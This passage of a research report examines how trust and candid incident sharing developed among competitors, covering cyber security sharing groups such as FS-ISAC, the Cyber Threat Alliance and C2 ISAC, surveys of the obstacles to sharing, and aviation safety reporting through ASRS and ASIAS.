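American firms surveyed in the same year saw legal concerns as a bigger obstacle than effort. Koepke (2017), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Incentives and Barriers*, asked security chiefs in 12 industries to rank eight obstacles to sharing, and 56% put legal and privacy concerns first. But she received only 25 responses, and only nine came from firms in a sharing group. Two or three more responses could have changed the order of many of her results.

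The most common reason her respondents gave for not joining a group, or not joining another one, was that the information was not good or useful enough. When she asked about obstacles within the firm, 60% said they lacked the people or money to process what they would receive. Legal fears and lack of time probably affect firms at different points. A lawyer can stop a firm from telling outsiders anything, while the effort of sharing matters once a busy employee has permission to do it.

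For *Cyber-security*, Messenger (2006) spent a year interviewing members and organisers of British and American groups on behalf of the British government's infrastructure security centre. They also said that legal agreements were necessary but not enough. Members needed the freedom to decide what to share, and recipients needed enough authority at their own firms to act on it. Members' expectations influenced them more than past events did, and they gave more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones. They may therefore be nervous even in a group that has never had a breach of confidentiality.

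Messenger also noticed that the same person could weigh the decision differently depending on their frame of mind. People who were thinking about their jobs saw the risks more clearly than the benefits. When they thought of themselves as professionals protecting the country's infrastructure, the benefits became more prominent. If she is right, people could be more candid in a conversation away from the office than in reply to an email that arrives between two internal meetings. But she drew this theory from the interviews and had yet to test it on working groups.

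ENISA's experts also found it hard to have a useful discussion with technicians, lawyers and managers in the same room, and wanted people who "speak the same language". The biggest problem they reported was a shortage of staff. Members often analysed shared information outside working hours, and firms were reluctant to lend their scarce specialists to the group. Some experts thought a membership fee encouraged people to share, presumably because firms that pay want something in return.

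There is still little research on these obstacles. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations about producing and sharing threat intelligence, partly because earlier work had not recorded where practitioners had the most difficulty. A survey this small can find problems that researchers have overlooked, but it can't show how common they are.

### Group size, turnover and time

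ENISA advises new groups to start small, but Koepke's respondents were not much concerned about size. When she asked them to rank five obstacles to working with others, 40% put establishing trust first, more than chose any other obstacle, and 40% put group size last. Among firms already in a group, 83% said a broad membership was very or extremely important.

Both views make sense if members want different things from the same organisation. A large group sees more attacks, so it can supply more indicators. A bank that wants to describe its own mistake needs to know who is listening, which is harder in a large group. The inner circles that ENISA found in many European groups allow a firm to receive indicators from the full membership and discuss its mistakes with a smaller audience.

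Turnover among representatives is a more serious problem, according to Messenger's interviews. The trust that mattered most came from knowing a particular person well enough to predict what he would do, and knowing his job title was not enough. Members valued having seen how someone behaved under pressure, such as whether he kept secrets and whether he treated a more naive colleague fairly when he could have exploited her. This trust survives small lapses because people blame the circumstances rather than the person, but a new representative has to earn it from the start.

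A Lithuanian forum described by ENISA avoids part of this problem by making membership personal. Experts who change jobs stay in the network and keep their relationships with the group, but the firms they leave may lose their connection to it.

None of these interviews or surveys shows how long trust takes to develop. The Swiss data offer a clue because length of membership varied, averaging seven years and reaching as many as 18. Ten more years of membership went with a frequency score only about 0.2 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. But newcomers in 2017 were joining a group with established customs, whose members already knew each other, so we can infer little from this result about a new group.

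Introductions can shorten the time it takes to build trust. Messenger found that a recommendation from a respected colleague gave a new person some initial trust. In Koepke's survey, 87% of respondents said having a trusted contact inside a group was very or extremely important in deciding to join. ENISA's experts said joint exercises also helped. They found trust harder to build in international groups because members had different cultural expectations about sharing.

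Personal contact also has benefits that the models leave out. Chi (2024), in *Sharing, Compared*, surveyed threat analysts about their professional networks for Pulsedive, which sells threat intelligence software. Pulsedive's *Sharing, Compared Part 1* (2024) reports that emotional support ranked low overall among the things analysts valued in these exchanges, but more respondents ranked it first than ranked any type of data first. Somebody who has just spent a weekend dealing with a break-in may want to talk to someone who has done the same, and they could well discuss what went wrong.

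### The dispute over anonymity

Personal trust is hard to combine with a rule that removes the sender's name. *Anonymity vs. Trust in Cyber-Security Collaboration* (Murdoch and Leaver, 2015) is named for this conflict. According to Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, the security specialist Alexandre Sieira calls it a trust paradox because the victim has to trust the recipients and the recipients have to trust the source.

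Surevine's *Countering the Cyber Threat through Trusted and Secure Cross-Domain Collaboration* (2015) argues for anonymity. Surevine supplied the software for a British scheme in which government and industry share threat information. The company found that most organisations were unwilling to share anything that revealed a past weakness, even inside a closed system, and it recommended removing identifying details at the moment of sharing. Surevine was promoting its own product, but its observation matches the fears that members describe in interviews.

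Anonymity also changes whom the recipient has to trust. If Bank A signed its report digitally, Bank B could verify that the report was genuine, but the signature would reveal who sent it. Surevine therefore preferred recipients to verify the platform that passed the report on. Bank B then relies on the platform to check that the sender is a real bank and that nobody has tampered with the report.

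The case for known identities is strongest when acting on a warning is expensive. Messenger found that a source's credibility mattered for this reason, since a security manager may need to justify a large expense to her board. A named source can also answer questions. In MELANI-net, a comment on the message board leads to a meeting, where members share most of the detail. Messenger's interviewees expected to reveal an incident gradually, which was compared to poker, where each player tries to gain as much as possible while exposing little. Gradual disclosure is difficult when members don't know who they are dealing with.

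As a compromise, a trusted third party can tell Bank B that a retail bank of similar size lost customer records through its help desk, and vouch for the account without naming Bank A. Messenger's interviewees thought both this and partial anonymity were useful. But the third party needs skilled staff, which Jisc gives as one reason why ISAC membership is often expensive.

Koepke's figures are consistent with the idea that an intermediary helps firms share incident information. Among members of sharing groups, 67% gave the group information about incidents, while only 31% of all respondents said they did or would share it directly with other firms. The pattern reversed for general advice on good practice, which 67% of members gave to the group and 85% of all respondents said they did or would share directly. The percentages in each pair come from different sets of respondents, and both sets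 were tiny, but the reversal is what one would expect if firms use the intermediary for information that embarrasses them.

Sieira suggested a model based on social networks, in which each contributor keeps the same pseudonym and recipients publicly rate what they receive. A source can then build a reputation without revealing its name. This might work well among hundreds of firms, but in a sector with six, rivals who worked out which firm was using a pseudonym could link that firm to all its earlier reports.

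A source's name matters more when the recipient can't check the information without it. Bank B can look up a suspicious address in its own records, whoever supplied it. But it has no similar way to verify a claim that a help desk failed because contractors had no second login check, so it needs to hear this from someone it knows or someone who has questioned the source.

### Counting who contributes

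When a platform records every submission, researchers can measure what members share instead of relying only on what they report. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (Gillard, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) examined the full history of a large community that Luxembourg's incident-response centre runs on MISP, a free platform for exchanging threat information. By February 2022, the community's 1,908 member organisations had posted 39,639 "events", each describing a threat and listing related indicators.

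About 75% of the organisations had never posted an event to the whole community. Ten organisations had posted two-thirds of these events, and the most active one had posted 19%. One person at another organisation accounted for 1,141 events, so the community could lose about 3% of its new material if that person changed jobs.

This looks like the free riding that Gordon and colleagues predicted, but a small firm may rarely be the first to see an attack, and members can also share privately in subgroups, which Gillard and colleagues could not observe. Sieira estimated that, in different communities, private or one-to-one exchanges settle at about 80% of all sharing. Jisc's report of his talk doesn't explain how he reached the figure, so it is best treated as an experienced practitioner's rule of thumb. If it is roughly right, a count of public posts misses most of the sharing, including the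 confidential conversations most relevant to this report.

The Swiss and Luxembourg figures both suggest that most members contribute little to the group as a whole, although nearly all the Swiss members approved of sharing. But the two studies covered different groups, and neither compared a member's answers with that member's record of sharing. A member who says she shares often may be thinking of phone calls that no platform records, or she may be overstating how much she shares.

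Counting posts can also reward low-quality contributions. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) points out that security software generates huge numbers of raw alerts, which a firm can submit to look active without doing the work of cleaning and explaining them. The paper proposes judging contributions by quality. A group that expelled members for posting too little, without looking at what they posted, might receive much more data without learning anything from it.

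### How much of it is new or useful

More than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to collect information about online threats during the pandemic, including malicious web domains. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found in *Helping hands* that the coalition mostly gathered material from existing industry sources. Abuse-detection systems had already identified 58.4% of the domains on its blocklist when it added them.

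The domains related to COVID-19 were more valuable, because existing systems already covered only 25.1% of them, but they made up just 1.4% to 3.6% of the list. The coalition automatically checked submissions against VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security companies, and set a high threshold for accepting them. This threshold kept false alarms low but also excluded many of the domains volunteers submitted.

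That result is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace trust in the source with checks on the content. A group that accepts a report only after others have confirmed it will tend to reject reports of attacks that nobody else has noticed yet. A group whose members know each other can accept such a report because they trust the colleague who sent it. Bouwman and colleagues studied volunteers rather than competing firms, but a bank ISAC that insisted on outside confirmation would face the same problem.

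Public feeds show what organisations share when confidentiality is not required. For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues collected about 6 million pieces of data from ten public sources between 2014 and 2023, all in a standard format called STIX. More than 90% of the data consisted of malware signatures and web addresses, although STIX can also describe attackers and their methods. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule that software could use to detect an attack, and 19% of the entries about attackers contained incorrect information.

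The simple data was useful. About 72% of the web addresses appeared in the feeds no later than they did on VirusTotal, which is early enough to block many of them while they are still active. Malware signatures arrived much more slowly. Different providers' data overlapped by only about 4%, so a firm that follows several sources sees more threats.

Effort is a more likely reason than fear of exposure for how little these feeds contain about methods. Fear can't fully explain it, since a firm could describe an attack without naming the victim. Software can export an address automatically, but an analyst has to write the explanation. This fits the Swiss finding that members who considered sharing laborious did less of it. Even with legal protection and strict confidentiality, a group might therefore share plenty of addresses and few explanations unless somebody has time to write them.

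### Whether members are safer

Evidence that a sharing group performs well internally is easier to find than evidence that it makes its members safer. In Gillard and colleagues' data, members took less time to complete the description of a threat as the years passed, and when more organisations took part and had more experience. But members had marked only 57% of the events as complete, so the result depends partly on who remembered to do so.

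In Koepke's study, two-thirds of members said that information from their groups had improved their security "a lot" or "a great deal", and the same proportion agreed that membership had encouraged their firms to invest in security. Gordon and colleagues' model instead predicts that members will cut their security spending. Membership might encourage investment because a warning about another bank's losses helps a security manager win a bigger budget. But judging by the percentages, only about six firms answered these questions, and firms that already take security seriously are more likely to join a group.

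ENISA calls the American ISACs effective, based on twenty years' experience. It also reports that most groups have trouble evaluating themselves, and that it is hard to measure how a sector's security has changed since its ISAC began.

Following individual alerts would be a better test of whether sharing helps than comparing breach counts at members and non-members. In Koepke's survey, 67% of the members had more than 10,000 employees, while 69% of the non-members had fewer than 1,000, so their breach counts would differ whether or not sharing helped. Members might even record more breaches because the group's alerts help them find intruders they would otherwise have missed. After a report like Bank A's went out, the group itself could record how many banks searched their records, how many found the same caller, and whether they found him in fewer than eleven days. It could do this only if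 the banks that found him were willing to say so.

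## How trust developed in cyber security sharing groups

Members of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing centre, took years to start sharing much. At first, its web portal received a submission about once every six months, according to Dark Reading's March 2011 article *How Wall Street Works With The Feds*. Some members feared that admitting to an attack would damage their image. Bill Nelson, who became the centre's chief executive in 2006, called the problem "a hard nut to crack".

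### A slow start in finance

FS-ISAC began in 1999 with, by its own account, a handful of security chiefs in a conference room. By early 2000 it had 17 member firms, which paid between $13,000 and $125,000 to belong, according to American Banker's *Shadowy Bank Security Network Had No Early Warning of Web Viruses*. Bank of America, Citigroup and J.P. Morgan had people on the board, and members could contribute anonymously. The centre still received very little from its members, although a new group today would probably be advised to start the same way, with a small membership that includes leading firms, a fee and the option of anonymity.

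One reason may be that anonymity offers little protection in a group of 17 firms. Tom Patterson, a consultant at KPMG, told American Banker that a victim was hard to disguise even after the centre had removed identifying details. A report would be much harder to trace to one of several thousand members, so anonymity may have become more useful as the centre grew.

In February 2000, attackers disrupted Yahoo, Amazon and eBay by flooding their sites with traffic, and the Associated Press reported that the banks' new centre, FS-ISAC, had known in advance. Stash Jarocki, a board member, angrily denied it. He also said that the publicity had led another 30 firms to consider joining, but there is no sign that the crisis made existing members more forthcoming. *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, an April 2004 review by the US Congress's auditors, found that the ISACs were still struggling to recruit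 members and build trusted relationships. FS-ISAC had only 68 members in about 2006.

Five years later FS-ISAC had 4,200 members, and some of them were much more open. Dark Reading found that members used the portal to report attacks and explain how they had detected and responded to them. The Options Clearing Corporation, a founding member that clears trades in equity derivatives, had made reporting to FS-ISAC a regular part of its incident response plan. It put its name on some submissions but not others, depending on how sensitive or severe the threat was.

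A threat intelligence committee also met by teleconference every two weeks. When a worm that exploited an unknown flaw appeared in autumn 2010, its members spent a couple of days comparing what they were seeing and worked out where the worm came from and what it carried. The clearing company's security chief, Dan DeWaal, said committee members could be frank with each other without worrying about "proprietary issues".

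It is hard to say when this openness began. In a collection of reminiscences that FS-ISAC published for its 25th anniversary, one member recalled the banks' joint work on commercial malware and stolen business accounts in the mid-2000s as an early example of open sharing. If that is right, members began sharing sensitive information about six years after the founding. The practices that Dark Reading described put the start no later than 2011, twelve years after it. Even this later date is somewhat uncertain, because many submissions were malicious addresses or malware analysis, and nobody has published a count of those that explained a firm's own mistakes.

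### Whose failure it was

The subject of that early cooperation may have mattered as much as the members' trust in each other. Criminals were stealing the online banking passwords of small companies, usually by infecting the companies' own computers. Michele Cantley, security chief at Regions Bank, told the House Financial Services Committee (2012) that banks had no direct control over those machines. A bank could therefore describe such a theft in detail without admitting a weakness in its own defences, whereas Bank A would have to admit one to describe what happened at its help desk.

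Banks also often denied responsibility for the losses. Jim Woodhill, who spoke for the victims at the same hearing, said that in hundreds of cases the bank had left its customer to bear the whole loss. Banks and their customers were opponents in dozens of lawsuits, so sharing this information was risky. But sharing it did little harm to a bank's standing with other banks, and every bank with business customers faced the same thieves. In 2010 FS-ISAC formed a task force of more than 120 people from financial firms and government agencies. It recommended ways to prevent, detect and respond to the thefts.

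People who ran the centre give different reasons for its progress. IQPC's *Agenda Day 2* (2019), which summarises a 2019 talk, lists secure anonymous submission and the traffic-light labels among the foundations of Nelson's model. Denise Anderson, who now runs the health sector's ISAC, put more weight on names. At a conference covered by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), she said that firms' reluctance to attach their names in FS-ISAC's early days had discouraged others, and that members shared more once they saw who was sharing.

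Both views could be right, but about different stages. Anonymity lets a nervous firm make its first submission, but it also prevents other firms from seeing who contributed, which might persuade them to do the same. The clearing company decided case by case whether to submit anonymously, so it had protection when it needed it, and other members could still see a respected firm taking part. FS-ISAC also let contributors choose which members would see a submission and whether it went to the government. Most submissions were still anonymous in 2011, so many firms evidently became regular contributors without ever becoming comfortable with being named.

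### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

In 2012 attackers began flooding American banks' websites with traffic to knock them offline, a campaign that US officials attributed to Iran. *Breaking the Cyber-Sharing Logjam* (Healey, 2015) reports that each newly targeted bank was likely to be overwhelmed quickly, but that after the first wave, banks that had already been hit told their competitors how to defeat the attacks. As a result, a bank that struggled on its first day under attack was unlikely to struggle on the second.

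One security manager remembered getting a voicemail from Nelson warning that the manager's company was about to be attacked, which gave its network team time to prepare. The company was on a free six-month trial of FS-ISAC at the time and has paid for membership ever since. Anderson recalled that the attackers also hit a small Midwestern bank, which they had mistaken for a large institution with the same name, and that FS-ISAC members sent staff to help the bank restart.

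This is the best-known success of any cyber security sharing group, but the attacks were unusually easy to talk about. Customers could see that a bank's website was down, so the bank had little left to hide. An outage also didn't imply that anyone had broken in. Mark Graff, security chief of the NASDAQ exchange company, had told Congress a few months earlier that most such attacks amounted to ringing a doorbell over and over. Because disclosing an attack did a bank so little harm, banks could have shared this recipe without trusting each other very much.

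The benefit was also immediate, because the same attackers were moving from bank to bank. When a customer database is stolen, rivals have less reason to help quickly, and the victim has more to lose by describing the theft. The 2012 response shows that fierce competitors will help each other against a visible common attacker. It is weaker evidence of whether Bank A would have explained its eleven-day delay the following year.

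FS-ISAC had also been preparing for years before the campaign. Its threat committee had met fortnightly since at least 2011, and since 2010 the centre had run exercises in which members practised responding to attacks on payment systems. Healey attributes the centre's success partly to deep trust between participants and more than fifteen years of commitment from bank executives. His account of the attacks comes from a conversation with FS-ISAC executives, who had reason to be proud of their response, and he does not compare the sector with one that faced similar attacks without such a group.

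Membership figures are inconclusive about how much the attacks changed. FS-ISAC had more than 4,400 members in June 2012, before the main campaign. In August 2016, Nelson said it had over 7,000, of which more than 3,200 had joined since January 2014 (CU Times, *FS-ISAC Chief Addresses Information Sharing at Virtual Cybersecurity Conference*, 2016). That implies roughly 3,800 members at the start of 2014, fewer than before the attacks. The centre may have changed how it counted members, but these figures show no sign of a rush to join during the attacks.

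Most of the later growth came from small firms. *Testimony of Bill Nelson* (Nelson, 2018) reports that more than 4,500 community banks and similar institutions had joined since 2014. Healey points out that most companies mainly consume security information rather than supply it, and a small credit union that joins for the alerts needs to trust FS-ISAC only a little. The centre now counts 5,000 financial firms in its community, but neither that figure nor the earlier growth shows whether trust rose or fell. A yearly count of the incident accounts that members share would be far more useful, but FS-ISAC has not published one.

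### A large group made of small ones

FS-ISAC handled its growth by forming smaller groups of members. Nelson told the Senate that it supported numerous "circles of trust", some for people in the same job, such as security chiefs or payments specialists, and some for similar institutions. There were a couple of dozen such groups by 2016, according to American Banker's *A Glimmer of Hope for Cyberthreat Data Sharing*, and the largest was a council of 3,500 small banks and credit unions. Each group had its own mailing list and committees.

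In 2016, eight of the biggest American banks formed their own sharing group. People familiar with the plan told the Wall Street Journal that the banks wanted it because attackers were more likely to target them than other members of FS-ISAC, as Fortune (2016) reported. The group became a subsidiary of FS-ISAC that studies risks to the financial system as a whole, and eight more institutions soon joined.

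One emergency call to the full membership about a new vulnerability drew more than 3,000 participants. A call that large spreads a warning quickly, but it is a bad place to admit a mistake. Healey found about two dozen tight private networks of highly skilled defenders outside the ISACs, and thought they might be the most effective form of sharing. They admitted only people who could act on what they heard, such as engineers able to change the systems that direct internet traffic. He also warned that such personal trust is slow to build and doesn't scale. A centre can make up for this by removing the names from what a small circle learns and passing it on to everyone else.

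### Rivals that sell technology

IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's centre, is a closer match to AI developers than a group of banks. A small group of leading American companies founded it in 2000. Twenty years later it had more than 100 members, and its *The Value of an Industry Information Sharing Forum* says that traditional competitors had become collaborators.

It attributes this mainly to routine contact. Analysts from member companies meet every week to discuss threats and incidents. They also talk in special interest groups, on subjects such as insider threats, and in a private channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service. Many of them already used Slack at work, so contributing took little of the effort that discouraged members in the Swiss survey. The companies have also worked together on less sensitive matters, including government cyber exercises and a 2009 assessment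 of risks to the whole sector, which gave their staff a chance to get to know each other.

But none of IT-ISAC's three examples of collaboration involves a member describing a break-in at their own company. In the first, a member receives a threatening ransomware email, and the centre concludes that it was a hoax after finding another organisation that received a similar message. In the second, a member reports a suspicious internet address. In the third, members advise a colleague who is having trouble with a data project. Members do present incidents at the weekly meetings, but IT-ISAC doesn't say how often these are their own, or when the practice began. It wrote the paper partly to attract members, so it would presumably have included a more impressive case if it had one that it could publish.

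The membership has also broadened to include food and agriculture companies and makers of election technology. A software firm has little to fear commercially from a grain company. So although more than 100 firms share information, the direct rivals among them may not share much with each other.

The Cyber Threat Alliance requires every member to share information about attacks, even though its members sell competing security products and such information is part of what they sell. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec formed the alliance in 2014, and it became an independent non-profit in 2017, when Check Point and Cisco joined. Its platform scores each submission and gives more points for context, such as the technique an attacker used, than for a bare indicator. A member that stays below the minimum can lose access to the others' submissions.

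The quota is a practical way to address free riding because the alliance only has to count what members submit. Extra points for context make members less tempted to meet the quota with raw, low-quality data, although any scoring system encourages them to send whatever earns points with the least effort.

Members also share research with each other before they publish it. In May 2018 Cisco told the other members about VPNFilter, malware that had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices, before announcing it publicly. The other members could then update their own products in time for the announcement. Cisco gave up a brief commercial advantage but still got credit for the discovery because it published under its own name.

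The alliance shows that rivals will trade valuable information under a binding quota. However, members nearly always report what their products detected at a customer, rather than how an intruder got into their own offices. The alliance's success therefore resembles the banks' work on stolen business accounts, and it's not clear that members have ever regularly shared reports of their own failures.

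### Telecoms companies start again

A sharing group doesn't become candid just because it has existed for a long time. American telecoms companies have been able to share information since 1984 through a coordinating centre that later became their ISAC. Unlike other ISACs, it sits inside the government, at the cyber security agency CISA. In May 2026, eight of the largest companies set up a private ISAC alongside it: AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo. They named it the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (C2 ISAC) and expected it to begin operating in June, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026).

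Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer and a member of the new board, explained the reasons to Cybersecurity Dive. Some companies had hesitated to put sensitive data into a group run by the government. He said firms spend longer reviewing what they will disclose when officials are present, but can be "a little more raw and early" among themselves. The companies had also realised that they were holding back too much. Some minor activity they had not thought worth mentioning turned out to be connected to larger attacks.

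The crisis in this case was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage operation that got into nine telecoms providers, according to IT Brew's *Telecom giants band together to form new ISAC*. Clancy said the response to it had increased the need for companies to work together privately. Rich Baich, AT&T's security chief and the new group's first chairman, said the founders created the group because the old centre covers too many subjects. The old centre will continue to handle physical hazards such as storms, and the founders will remain members.

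They still intend to tell the government what they learn. Clancy plans to talk freely in private and then pass on the useful parts. FS-ISAC similarly let each contributor decide whether agencies would see a submission. FS-ISAC's *Intelligence Sharing 2.0* calls the centre's independence from government critical to its success. As a private group, FS-ISAC has an interest in saying this, but the experience of the telecoms companies, which had tried the alternative for decades, also suggests it.

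The group started with eight members, but its founders were not trying to keep smaller companies out. Clancy said the group would not be fully effective until it had more members, although it had no timetable for admitting them. Attackers can use a small carrier's network to reach a large carrier's customers, so permanently excluding small carriers would leave gaps. Eight security chiefs can more easily agree on rules and get to know each other than a larger group can. The group will find it harder to decide whether the twentieth member gets everything the first eight get.

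Some of these companies already shared information before C2 ISAC existed. T-Mobile had told others how to recognise SIM boxes, devices that criminals use to send spam calls and messages, because the computer controlling a box on one network may be on another. Clancy had also learned a technique from a rival operator for dealing with networks that make attackers' traffic appear to come from people's homes. C2 ISAC may therefore formalise existing relationships more than it creates new ones. If so, an early success would make trust seem to have developed faster than it did.

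### Groups that stalled

Readers can easily overestimate how often sharing works, because successful groups publish anniversary pages and send their chief executives to testify, while a failed group may leave only an abandoned website. *Building a National Cyber Information-Sharing Ecosystem* (Bakis and Wang, 2017) is unusual because it describes a group that struggled. Bakis and Wang wrote it for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

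The Western Cyber Exchange started in 2010 to serve companies, universities and public bodies in Colorado, Wyoming and New Mexico. It never agreed on a shared purpose or operating principles, its members had little in common, and it was short of money and trust. In 2016 it changed its name to the National Cyber Exchange and restructured. Bakis and Wang don't separate the effects of these problems, which probably reinforced one another. A group without a clear purpose has trouble persuading firms to pay, and without that money it can't hire the staff who would make it useful.

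They found a subtler problem at the Advanced Cyber Security Center in Massachusetts, which they otherwise considered a success. Its more skilled members worried that less skilled ones would carelessly expose shared information, for instance by letting an attacker notice that someone had recognised his methods. After more than five years, the centre had still not reached its full potential. The risk of careless exposure gives large firms a reason, unrelated to competition, to prefer sharing with equally skilled firms.

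A group can also end while its members still want it. Clancy, then security chief at a financial clearing house, told Congress in 2012 about a pilot in which the government gave 16 financial firms advanced and partly classified information about cyber espionage. He said the pilot had changed how the firms assessed their risks, but had effectively stopped in December 2011 for reasons unclear to him. Since then, he said, more than five institutions had seen activity from attackers first identified through the pilot. The pilot depended on a government decision that the firms could not control, which may be another argument for groups that firms run themselves.

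### What the dates allow us to compare

The four comparison dates are patchy even for the best-known groups:

| Group | Founding | Written rules signed | Regular exchange of indicators | Regular exchange of incident accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | 1999 | Not established | By 2011 | Between the mid-2000s and 2011 |
| IT-ISAC | 2000 | Not established | By 2020 | Not established |
| Cyber Threat Alliance | 2014 | Not established | By 2017 | Not established |
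| C2 ISAC | 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The only estimate of how long a group takes to start sharing sensitive information comes from FS-ISAC, which took somewhere between six and twelve years, a wide range. FS-ISAC started when hardly anyone had experience of running such a group, so a group founded today might move faster.

All four groups started with a few founders, so starting small can't explain why one group became candid sooner than another. FS-ISAC's members shared the least when the group was smallest. A group may still need to be small for its members to speak frankly, but they also need something they are able and willing to discuss.

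A shared crisis can give firms something to discuss. A crisis in 2000 only drew interest from possible members, while in 2012 banks that already knew each other responded to one by exchanging defences within days. Salt Typhoon prompted large telecoms companies to exclude officials from their discussions. These cases suggest that a crisis speeds up sharing most when firms already have relationships. But three cases are very few, and people tend to remember and write about crises that brought firms together, rather than those after which firms called their lawyers and shared nothing.

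Most of these groups also had some continuity among their staff. Nelson led FS-ISAC for at least twelve years. Anderson took her experience of FS-ISAC to the health sector, and Clancy took his experience of sharing among financial firms to telecoms. C2 ISAC's executive director, Valerie Moon, had worked at both CISA and the FBI. Managers like these are about the closest equivalent an industry has to the experienced players in the laboratory games.

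It is much harder to show that a large member has to go first. Anderson's remark about members seeing who was sharing is consistent with that idea, but she didn't say which firms they saw. None of these groups has named its first important contributor. The Cyber Threat Alliance avoids the problem of who goes first by requiring every member to contribute.

New groups can also copy the procedures of older ones. The Northeast Ohio CyberConsortium began in 2015 on the model of the Massachusetts centre, with changes to avoid its mistakes, and Bakis and Wang judged that it was sharing effectively by May 2017. That was much faster than FS-ISAC, though the consortium's members came from many industries and mostly did not compete, and Bakis and Wang don't specify how sensitive their exchanges were. Some of the delay in the early centres probably came from having to invent their procedures.

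## How trust developed in aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and chemicals

Unlike a bank reporting a break-in, which can blame a criminal, an airline reporting that its crew misread an instruction has to admit its own failure. Aviation and nuclear power have nevertheless found ways for competitors or peers to learn from such reports, and carmakers and chemical companies have partly done so. In three of these four industries, firms began doing this only after a disaster.

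### A near miss that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

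The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised to waive discipline for most people who reported promptly. William Reynard, who later directed the system that replaced it, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots and others had misgivings because the agency collecting their admissions could also punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to take over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

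It received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to Billings, a NASA researcher. Its staff sent 130 bulletins about possible hazards. By the time Billings wrote, the FAA and others had replied to 108 and were acting on 70. FS-ISAC's web portal, by comparison, at first received about two submissions a year.

In Reynard's account, a lawyer reads each report first. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department with the reporter's name still attached, and reports of accidents go to the accident investigators. Any other report goes to an analyst who has worked in the part of aviation it concerns and may telephone the reporter to ask what happened. The analyst then removes the strip that identifies the reporter, posts it back as proof of filing, and deletes the names of people, companies and aircraft from the report. Within days, the reporter also gets a letter of thanks and the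 latest safety newsletter. Reynard thought this mattered a good deal, because people stop reporting when nothing seems to come of their reports.

Reporters have two kinds of protection. Under "use immunity", the FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it. Under "transactional immunity", the reporter escapes the penalty for the violation itself. Reynard thought only use immunity was indispensable. In 1979 the FAA limited transactional immunity to pilots who had broken the rule inadvertently, had no violation in the previous five years and sent the report within ten days. The FAA could still record the violation, but it would not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. Reynard thought the original, broader waiver would eventually have brought down the whole programme, because it was hard to reconcile with effective enforcement.

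By 1997, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System was receiving about 32,000 reports a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. More than 70% of the first 297,000 reports involved human error, and Reynard found that most reporters were frank about their own mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), by Trout, Koyejo and dozens of co-authors, cites the system as a model for AI incidents.

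However, these candid reports come from individuals, not companies. A pilot doesn't need the airline's permission to file, so the report doesn't pass through a company lawyer, who might have cut a detail like Bank A's eleven-day delay. In return, the pilot gets protection for their licence and career. NASA then publishes many of the reports in an open database, so airlines can learn from each other's failures without having agreed to trust each other. The ASRS shows how to get honest accounts from people in an industry quickly, but not whether companies would provide them.

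### Ten years of talks about flight data

Airlines had two richer sources of their own. Flight recorders can show whether a crew approached a runway too fast, even if nobody noticed at the time, and many airlines routinely analyse these recordings. Airlines also run programmes in which employees report their own safety violations to the company and the FAA without fear of punishment. Pooling either source would expose an airline's own operations.

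Airlines were wary of sharing safety data. When their trade association held a first meeting on exchanging it, only seven turned up, according to Aviation Week's *Air Transport Association headquarters*. The others stayed away because they thought they would have to exchange data at the meeting. *Aviation Safety*, a review of the flight-data programmes by the US Congress's auditors, lists three worries, none of them about competitors: that the FAA would use the data for enforcement, that journalists would obtain it under freedom of information law, and that plaintiffs would obtain it through the courts.

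Rosenkrans, in *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)*, puts the talks and rule-making that followed at about ten years. They ended in April 2004, when the FAA issued guidance on flight-data programmes. The airlines then gave up control of their data in small steps:

| Date | What the airlines allowed |
|---|---|
| 2004 | FAA staff could see an airline's trends at briefings, but the data stayed with the airline |
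| 2006 | A joint committee could run approved queries on servers inside each airline, and only summaries left the building |
| 2007 | A neutral operator could combine de-identified data from several airlines with government records, such as radar and weather |
| 2010 | Each airline could compare its own safety measures with an industry average |
| 2015 | Analysts could join up different records of the same flight |

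The 2006 step was a NASA-led trial that required little trust from the airlines. Each airline copied its data to a server on its own premises after removing nearly everything except the month, the airports and runways, and the aircraft model. *Voluntary Aviation Safety Information-Sharing Process* (Chidester, 2007) reports that the server logged every search so that the airline could check what outsiders had searched for. By the end of April 2006, the archive held more than 200,000 flights. The competitors Delta, United, Southwest, Alaska and JetBlue were all taking part, though United was not yet supplying data.

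The permanent programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), began in October 2007. Seven airlines signed agreements at the start, by ASIAS's own count. Other official counts range from four to eleven, probably because some include airlines carried over from the trial. MITRE, the non-profit whose staff wrote about the struggling cyber exchange in Colorado, runs the programme. A board of airlines, unions, manufacturers and government agencies must approve each analysis.

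### Who may look

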